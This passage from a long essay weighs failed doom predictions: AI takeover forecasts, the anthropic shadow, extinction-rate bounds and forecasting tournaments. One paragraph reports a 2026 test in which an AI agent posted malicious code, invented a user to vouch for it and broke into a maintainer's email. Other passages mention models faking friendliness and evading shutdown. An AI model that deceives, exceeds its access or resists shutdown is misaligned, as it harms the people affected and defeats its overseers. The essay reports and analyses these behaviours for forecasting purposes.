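If there has been no takeover by November 2029, many people will say that Christiano was wrong. Going by the middle two rows, they could reasonably trust him somewhat less. The 50 percent figure is also conditional, so it would hardly be tested if the companies slowed down. But if he or others repeat a 10 percent warning every year and nothing happens for ten years, trust should fall from 50 to 26 percent, and the modesty of each warning will be a weaker excuse.

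A period without disaster is also a weaker test of a prediction of doom if the dangerous technology was not built during it. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. If the year passes without it, that would count against his timing but would be little evidence about whether people could control it. Much stronger evidence against him would be people remaining in control after superintelligence arrived. NASA had a similar problem with the Shuttle, because launches in mild weather could not show how freezing weather would affect it.

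Christiano's warning also doesn't fit Landau-Taylor's pattern especially well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he changed his mind partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are evidence about what the systems can do, regardless of the public mood, but the claim that they would seize power needs a separate argument.

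### Can anything refute a warning about AI?

Landau-Taylor complains that careful prophets speak only of possible scenarios, and so are "never publicly proven wrong". He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, deliberately gives no dates. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a murderous superintelligence, not for the superintelligence itself as proof. When current models behave well, they say, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its real goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone,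 but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

Commenters on the essay answered, as Yudkowsky had in his dialogue about Bankman's fund, that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. This is a good explanation of why evidence might be missing, but it doesn't replace that evidence. It can justify taking the danger seriously. Near certainty is much harder to justify this way, because it requires some positive reason to think the theory is right.

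Optimists face the same difficulty, because good behaviour by current models supports neither side if both sides' theories predict it. Unlike Yudkowsky, however, Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long intermediate stage in which it can resist control in some situations but not others. They expect engineers to be able to find and fix problems during this stage, as OpenAI did between its first GPT model and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think such fixes will not carry over to a system strong enough to defeat its makers.

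Evidence from that intermediate stage has begun to arrive. Field reports Christiano's account of a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public website to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. The incident makes it harder to argue that deception is only a theoretical worry. But Barnett and colleagues already expected models to cheat for a high score, and their account of the intermediate stage suggests that people would discover such behavior, as they did here. Incidents that engineers repeatedly failed to fix, or discovered only long afterwards, would be clearer evidence against their view.

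Even modest probabilities can be refuted if there are enough of them. A forecaster who gives thirty independent warnings of 10 percent each has only a 4 percent chance of seeing none come true if the probabilities are right. Annual warnings of an AI takeover cannot provide such a test, because they all depend on the same assumptions and would take thirty years to collect. Forecasts of smaller events could provide it, for example whether a new model will deceive its testers or whether a known fault will survive the next round of training. People on both sides could publish their probabilities for a few dozen of these events before each major release.

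## Does it matter that only survivors can look back?

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Every list of such predictions therefore contains only failures, whether extinction was always unlikely or humanity has been very lucky. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that "we have always survived" proves little or nothing about how dangerous the world is.

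Observers can see only a past that allowed them to exist, a kind of limit that philosophers call an observation selection effect. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applies this idea to events that could destroy the Earth, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom argue that we can't infer that such events are extremely rare from the nearly four billion years that life on Earth has lasted, because "observers are by definition in places lucky enough to have avoided destruction". In their view, our survival doesn't seem to rule out even the possibility that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years.

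### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom coined the title phrase for past catastrophes that nobody could look back on because they would have left no survivors. They argue that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of such catastrophes, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Ćirković had already argued in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday that would have prevented our existence.

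In their main example, each period brings a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Imagine 1,000 planets that go through one such period:

- 500 have no eruption.
- 50 have an eruption that people survive.
- 450 have an eruption that kills everyone.

People remain on 550 planets, and 50 of those have had an eruption. That is about 9 percent, while the true chance was 50 percent. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. If every eruption is fatal, survivors will find none in their past, however common eruptions are.

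*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, applies this point to prophecy. Ryan Briggs had pointed out that people have often predicted that super-beings would end the world and have always been wrong. The blogger replies that "[f]or all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job," because we can notice a preacher's mistake only in a world that didn't end.

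Even if this is right, it applies only to predictions of total extinction. If the war that Stanley Baldwin feared in 1932 had ended European civilisation, plenty of people elsewhere would have survived to say he was right. The same goes for the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted. The anthropic shadow is therefore no reason to discount these failed predictions.

### Two effects that cancel

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic of the example but not the conclusion. The figure of 1 in 11 is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the chance of an eruption is 50 percent. Real survivors have the opposite problem, because they know how many eruptions they have found and want to estimate the chance. Thomas argues that their evidence affects the estimate in three steps:

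1. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare.
2. Given that people have survived, the observed frequency of eruptions points to a true rate that is higher than the observed one.
3. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true rate after all, provided that the record is long enough.

In his view, the argument for the shadow relies on the second step and neglects the first.

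To see the cancellation in numbers, suppose that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They are weighing whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Either way, each eruption has a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 in favour of 1 in 11 |
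| They find exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 in favour of 1 in 2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 in favour of 1 in 11 |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, and it favours the higher risk. But a planet with that risk had only about 1 chance in 700 of lasting 11 periods. The combined ratio of 72 is the same as the ratio for a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses, when comparing a 1 in 11 chance of heads with a 1 in 2 chance, so the danger to the observers doesn't change the result.

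### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

A commenter on the Cold Button Issues post made the same point with an example in which someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times, and after each head there is some chance that they paint a blue tile red. People whose tile is still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest, but they should still estimate the bias by counting heads. The blogger objected that a person can see either a blue tile or a red one, whereas nobody can find that they are dead. The commenter agreed that the cases differ but couldn't see why the difference should change the answer.

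Thomas examines this objection through two analogies that make it look convincing. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about small fish, since she couldn't have caught any. But suppose she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The big holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught one. So evidence can be informative even when the observer couldn't have obtained any other.

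In the other analogy, David seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. That shows nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians however unhealthy it was. If he had instead picked ten random young people who ate this diet and all had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it.

Humanity doesn't exactly match either group, so Thomas makes a more direct comparison. Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could have ended his species before he was born. His contemporary Jill lives on Mars, where people face no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's history and finds occasional eruptions, none of which caused extinction. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so the selection effect doesn't apply to her, and she can use the frequency of eruptions to estimate the risk.

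Jack and Jill can then share everything they know about both planets. The only relevant difference left is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why either fact should be evidence about volcanoes, so Jack should accept Jill's estimate. If that is right, a failed prediction of extinction counts against the person who made it as much as a failed prediction of rain with the same probability.

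### Reasoning from one's own existence

Thomas assumes that Jill should treat eruptions like tosses of a coin. That is open to dispute, because eruptions affect how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about what people should infer from finding themselves alive. There are two main rules:

- The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist.
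- The self-indication assumption tells people to count their own existence as evidence for a world with many observers.

Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. A person is more likely to be among the first hundred billion humans if few others will follow, so humanity will probably end sooner than one would otherwise think. Self-indication gives extra weight to populous worlds, which cancels this effect.

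Neither rule supports the anthropic shadow in a simple case from Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023). Suppose a cold war has either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and the two are equally likely at the outset. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone born afterwards knows that humanity survived, which had a 1 percent chance if the risk was 99 percent and a 90 percent chance if it was 10 percent. Both rules give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was the lower one. They agree because both remaining possibilities contain the same number of people, two billion.

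Self-indication and self-sampling can disagree when the future population is still uncertain. The economist Philip Trammell gives an example in which the yearly risk of extinction is either 50 or 10 percent, with even odds, and the world lasts at most three years. Under self-indication, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, someone alive in the second year should put the probability of the higher risk at 36 percent. Under self-sampling it is 40 percent, because of the doomsday argument. Either way, surviving the first year has made the higher risk less likely. Under the extreme form of the anthropic shadow, the probability would stay at 50 percent.

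A rule that did this would have to first fix the time at which a person lives, then pick out the possible worlds in which someone is alive at that time. Trammell thinks nobody has argued for such a rule. Toby Crisford, who had already described the cancellation in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), adds that the rule would also require a very large number of inhabited planets. People would have to compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planets' histories, and nobody knows what "the same point" would mean for aliens.

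Crisford also shows what goes wrong if people learn nothing from surviving. Someone playing Russian roulette picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player survives the first round and has to play again. A player who thinks survival is uninformative has no reason to keep the same gun. But planning to keep it gives about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while planning to switch gives about 1 chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees a turn with the dangerous gun.

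Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors still defend the anthropic shadow. They imagine a catastrophe that sterilises half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years. Earth would then have about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years, but with enough planets some would survive, and only those would have observers. Turchin accepts that we are more likely to find ourselves in a universe where such catastrophes are rarer, but argues that some minimum risk may apply to every habitable planet. He fears that a catastrophe could be long overdue, like the bursting of an overinflated balloon, and that a small human action, such as warming the climate further, could set it off.

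The fact that only survivors can look back gives no reason to suspect a risk that high. If physicists had independent evidence that every habitable planet faces such a risk, that evidence would be the reason to worry, and our survival would not refute it, just as a run of heads does not refute earlier proof that a coin is fair. Turchin's point about human action is more important, because past stability is weak evidence about what happens when people do something new to the climate.

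The underlying theory is also unsettled. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another rule, closely related to self-sampling, for deciding what to infer from one's own existence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) discusses whether the existence of life is evidence or something to take for granted. Thomas would rather not delay ordinary reasoning about chance until these questions are settled. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, and should not worry much about what they would believe if they had no idea who or where they were.

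### The natural extinction rate

If survival is evidence, 200,000 years of it should say something about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how much. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall consider a risk that high almost impossible. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have had one chance in ten, so they consider the true risk likely lower. The 95 percent zero-failure bound falls between the two, at about 1 in 67,000. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the "likely" bound drops to 1 in 870,000.

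They worried, however, about selection. If humans needed a very long time to develop science, any human scientist would find a long past, however dangerous the world was. They tested four models of how long this development takes. In the simplest, where it depends on a single chance event, correcting for selection raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. In that model, the few survivors who developed science on a very dangerous planet would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short past.

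The bounds fail only if development takes a nearly fixed time, close to the full 200,000 years. In that case, the correction leaves almost no information in the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible, because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that no correction is needed even then. The corrected calculation assumes that humans survived long enough to become scientists, and counts only their survival since then as evidence. But surviving that long is also evidence of low risk. Once he includes it, the time needed to develop science affects the probability of the evidence equally for every possible extinction rate, so it cancels out and the original bounds stand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also end up trusting those bounds,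 so the dispute makes little difference to their conclusion.

Thomas's correction to Tegmark and Bostrom has a similar result. They had tried to avoid selection effects by using the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were common, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that vacuum decay strikes a given region less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas points out that counting the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay gives a stricter limit of once every 4.5 billion years. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a published comment on their argument, adds that their method works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped planets from forming.

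People who still distrust the human record can look at records that don't depend on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and one estimate of the typical lifespan of human-like species is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. For mammals, the highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 per million species each year, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. All these figures are consistent with their bounds.

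Near misses are informative too. The largest eruption of the past two million years occurred about 74,000 years ago, and researchers disagree about whether it nearly wiped out humanity. But most great ape populations show no collapse around that time, which makes it less likely that humans survived only by extraordinary luck.

### Survival counts only against dangers that were present

Volcanoes and asteroids threatened our ancestors for all of those 200,000 years, but nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits don't generally apply to disasters that become possible only after people develop some technology, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same exception. This exception holds whether or not Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, because the years before a danger existed don't count as trials of it.

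| Danger | Years of exposure without the outcome | 95% zero-failure bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from natural causes | 200,000 | 0.0015% (1 in 67,000) |
| Nuclear war since August 1945 | 81 | 3.6% |
| Takeover by AI more capable than people | 0 | 100% |

A 3.6 percent chance of nuclear war each year would make at least one war in a century almost certain, so the bound rules out very little. The count of 81 trials may also be too high. If nearly all the danger comes from crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and there have been five of them, the record contains only five trials and the bound rises to 45 percent per crisis.

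*Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) shows that how much the years without nuclear war since 1962 should lower an estimate of the yearly risk depends on how certain the estimate was. Suppose someone in 1962 expected a comparable crisis in 4 percent of years and gave each crisis a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, for a yearly risk of 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of 62 years without nuclear war is 54 percent. If the person was very unsure and thought the yearly risk could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent, those 62 years lower the estimate from 1 percent to about 0.64 percent. If they were almost certain that it was 1 percent, the estimate falls only to 0.99 percent.

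Dynomight suspects that people who disagree about whether survival counts as evidence often really disagree about how much confidence the original estimate deserved. A friend who juggles chainsaws for a few months without an accident hasn't shown that the hobby is safe. That's because we already had good reason to think it dangerous, not because only a surviving juggler could tell us about it. Nobody understands international politics well enough to be almost certain of a 1 percent risk, so Dynomight thinks the quiet years should lower the estimate somewhat.

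A long record can also help us assess a danger that is partly new. Infectious disease is ancient, but modern travel can spread it much faster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if a natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and probably by more than 870. Anyone who believes the risk is that high has to explain what could have increased it so much.

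No such calculation is possible for AI more capable than people, because there is no natural risk to start from. With zero trials, the chance of seeing no failures is 1 whatever the failure rate, so the record can't exclude any rate and the zero-failure bound is 100 percent. An estimate therefore has to come from something other than how long humanity has survived, and the bound is not itself evidence of danger. One could count AI as another new technology and cite the earlier ones that people survived, but the argument would then depend on that choice of reference class. Years spent with today's AI systems count as trials of more capable ones only to the extent that the two would fail in the same ways.

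## Do arguments for AI danger and rapid change rely on short records too?

People who expect AI to bring danger or upheaval also cite short records. They point out that more capable species have displaced weaker ones, that nobody has stopped a useful technology, and that economic growth has already jumped to a much higher rate twice. Sceptics answer that AI has always disappointed. These arguments depend on the same four premises as the arguments about jobs and failed prophecies.

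### More capable species and societies

The strongest cases of displacement come from the spread of humans around the world. Most of the largest animals in Australia, the Americas, Madagascar and New Zealand died out after people arrived. A changing climate may have contributed to the extinctions in Australia and the Americas, but it can hardly explain those in New Zealand, where the moa, a giant flightless bird, disappeared within about two centuries of people's arrival.

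The claim that the more capable have *always* displaced the weaker is false. Elephants, giraffes and lions still live alongside humans in Africa, and rats and crows thrive in cities. Among human societies, Germanic peoples took over the western Roman Empire, the Mongols conquered China, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. The European conquest of the Americas fits the claim better, but disease killed far more people there than weapons did.

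*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that people worried about AI tended to start from a more careful version of this argument, that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Even this version has few independent cases, because humans are the more intelligent species in all of them, however many animals died out. Counting each landmass as a separate test gives perhaps half a dozen cases, all involving the same species of hunter.

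Whether AI belongs on the list is also unclear. Engineers choose how to train an AI and can test it before release, while mammoths had no such control over the people who hunted them. The best reply is that people rarely set out to exterminate a species. They wanted meat and farmland, and extinctions were a side effect. If AI systems develop goals that compete with human needs, and people can't stop them, the same mechanism could operate. But whether they will develop such goals depends on how training works, and past extinctions provide no evidence about that.

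Africa may be the most useful exception. A common explanation is that its large animals survived because they evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt as hunters slowly improved. If that is right, the weaker side fares better when the stronger one develops gradually. This is only one case, but it is relevant to how fast AI should advance, which the slogan leaves out.

### Has anyone ever stopped a useful technology?

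Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes a common argument that resisting AI is as hopeless as weavers' resistance to mechanical looms was. The ethicist who wrote the article calls the argument misleading. Enthusiasts use it to tell others to adapt, and pessimists use it to conclude that nobody can prevent a dangerous AI from being built.

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, went looking for exceptions. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger:

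- Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power spread from the 1950s, but Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.
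- Human challenge trials test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. They might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

A defender of the slogan can answer that people only delayed these technologies. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, but France kept its own. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. The answer is fair, but it changes the claim from "nobody can hold back a useful technology" to "nobody can hold one back everywhere forever". The new claim is much harder to refute, because any technology still on hold might yet appear.

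The slogan also suffers from survivorship bias, because a technology that researchers abandoned early may never have become useful enough to remember. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven further candidates the group had not investigated, including human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. But Heninger chose his cases because people had held back, so they can refute "never" but don't show how often restraint succeeds.

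AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted. Most of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, and an earlier vaccine might not have earned its maker much more. A stronger version of the slogan would therefore cover only technologies whose developers can keep much of the gain. None of the three cases clearly refutes that version. AI probably falls under it, because companies expect to profit directly. Microsoft had already put $10 billion into OpenAI when AI Impacts wrote its summary.

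Two other differences make AI harder to hold back. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant long before it is finished, but a data centre training a new AI may look like one updating a search engine. And the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount built, so half as many reactors meant about half the waste. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the world, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would still fail, because those rules stopped nuclear power in Italy but not in France. A delay of a decade or two would still be valuable to anyone who only wants more time to prepare, and the three cases show that societies can impose one even when they give up a lot to do so.

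### Three eras of growth

Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with the arrival of farming and industry is based on a statistical model. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson found that three eras of steady exponential growth fit well with 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. He added an earlier era in which the largest animal brains grew.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
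|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If growth sped up by a similar factor in a fourth era, between 140 and 250, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks instead of every 6.3 years. Hanson thought such a change likely within a century if the economy can speed up again and the next transition resembles the earlier ones. He admitted that this sounds fantastic, but noted that an accurate forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before farming or industry.

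The record contains two transitions in world output, or three if growth in brain size is included, which Hanson says is not directly comparable. The speed-ups are similar in size, but those sizes depend on the model. The 6.3-year doubling time comes from the model, and the economy has never grown that fast. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in his model this was because the world was in the middle of a slow transition. A second model, with four eras instead of three, fitted almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7) and gave possible doubling times for the next era from under three weeks to four years. The data barely distinguish the two models, so they cannot support a forecast as precise as two weeks.

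Hanson's estimates of the timing are weaker still. If the industrial era had lasted through as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming era, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. Another way of counting gave 2067 or 2075. In his preferred model, industrial growth overtakes the older kind of growth in 2020, which implies that the world economy should then have been growing by nearly 6 percent a year. Official figures for the 2010s are between 3 and 4 percent. Differences in measuring output may explain part of the gap, but the model has done poorly so far. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a faster era.

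On a rival reading of the same history, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger, rather than in separate eras, because more people have more ideas, which feed more people. The growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, output reaches infinity on a definite date. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tested and rejected the version in which B is 1. David Roodman replied in the discussion of the essay that any B above zero leads to the same explosion, and that he had estimated B at about 0.55. But he also accepted that growth may have sped up in a few separate episodes, possibly all in the past, and that the data are so poor that elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal argument.

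Hanson cites an older model of this kind as a warning against taking such curves literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article predicting that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they put in the title. That Friday has now passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Like Malthus, von Foerster and his colleagues had described a real pattern shortly before it ended. Their curve had fitted many centuries of history, but birth rates fell soon after the article appeared.

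The growth record is much more useful for answering the objection that explosive growth would break a long pattern of steady growth, so anyone who predicts it needs extraordinary evidence. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky replies that growth has been steady only recently, whether it sped up gradually or in jumps. He sees no strong reason to expect the eras to follow a regular pattern, though he thinks Hanson's extrapolation is reasonable as a best guess. His reply requires only that growth rates have changed enormously before, which nobody seriously disputes.

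Whether AI would change growth rates again depends on the mechanism. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, finds that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers almost completely. Machines could then build more machines without waiting for the population to grow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small difference in returns decides the outcome. If doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output, returns diminish and growth eventually settles down, but if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit. We can't tell from two past transitions which of these would happen in an AI economy.

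### "AI has always disappointed"

Sceptics mainly cite past collapses in AI funding and failed forecasts. Funding for AI research collapsed in the mid-1970s, after governments lost patience with slow progress, and again in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. Researchers call these periods AI winters. As for the forecasts, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

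The best version of the argument is that researchers repeatedly mistook success on simple problems for progress towards general intelligence, and their funders believed them. This mechanism is plausible and was a good reason for caution in 1990. But two AI winters are a small sample. Even if every AI boom had ended in a winter, the rule of succession would give the next boom a 25 percent chance of avoiding one.

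What counts as a disappointment also matters. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the chess forecast that failed in 1968 was wrong about the timing but right that a machine could do it. A list of enthusiasts' failed forecasts also leaves out forecasts that were too cautious, which have recently become common.

Mathematics now provides the clearest exception. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. Five years earlier, AI systems had struggled with simple school word problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

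The pseudonymous blogger djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that a few years ago people were mocking the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The early failures at multiplication were a poor guide to how well later systems would do at mathematics.

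These results refute "always", but they don't show that AI will now succeed at everything. As with any record, a list of solved problems has to be compared with the number attempted. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten are missing from the release. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answer, which is seldom possible in management or medicine. The results don't rule out a third AI winter either. Investors in British railways lost fortunes in the 1840s even though the trains worked, and investors in AI could too.

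### Two groups, two histories

A study by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much people's choice of historical record can matter. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people whose past predictions had been unusually accurate. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

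The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that might settle the dispute. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The results later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

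Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

Both starting points are historical records with large exceptions. The world changed slowly for most of history, but not in the century after 1850, and elephants are still alive in Africa. Neither record could move someone from 0.12 to 20 percent, because that takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. On Haldane's assumptions, where four successes gave a ratio of 5, a ratio of 208 would take 207 successes in a row.

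The best question the participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but the sceptics thought a yes very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence came from the concerned group worrying less if the answer was no.

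The groups were closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median date for AI having at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. So the sceptics may have accepted much of the comparison with other species and disagreed mainly about when it would apply.

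The study had 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe. Other adversarial collaborations also make the failure to converge less surprising. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their academic opponents. Only about 34 percent reported that anyone's beliefs had changed, and another 41 percent said it was complicated.

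### Checking the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute had already collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of those 38 questions concerned AI's results on standard tests. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

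| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four probably had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Treated as a single case, they give a ratio of roughly 2.5.

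The Olympiad question is in the table only because AI won gold by 2025. Forecasters had to name the year in which AI would win, so slower progress would have left the question open. Leaving it out raises the averages to 12 and 30 percent, and the experts still do better.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Perhaps specialists expect too much of technology in general, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations were right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

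In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This doesn't support the conclusion that people who underestimated AI in 2022 must also be underestimating the danger by 2100. The reason may be that sceptics already expect AI to become very capable. Those in the 2023 study gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work, slightly more than the concerned group did. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would have risen only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent.

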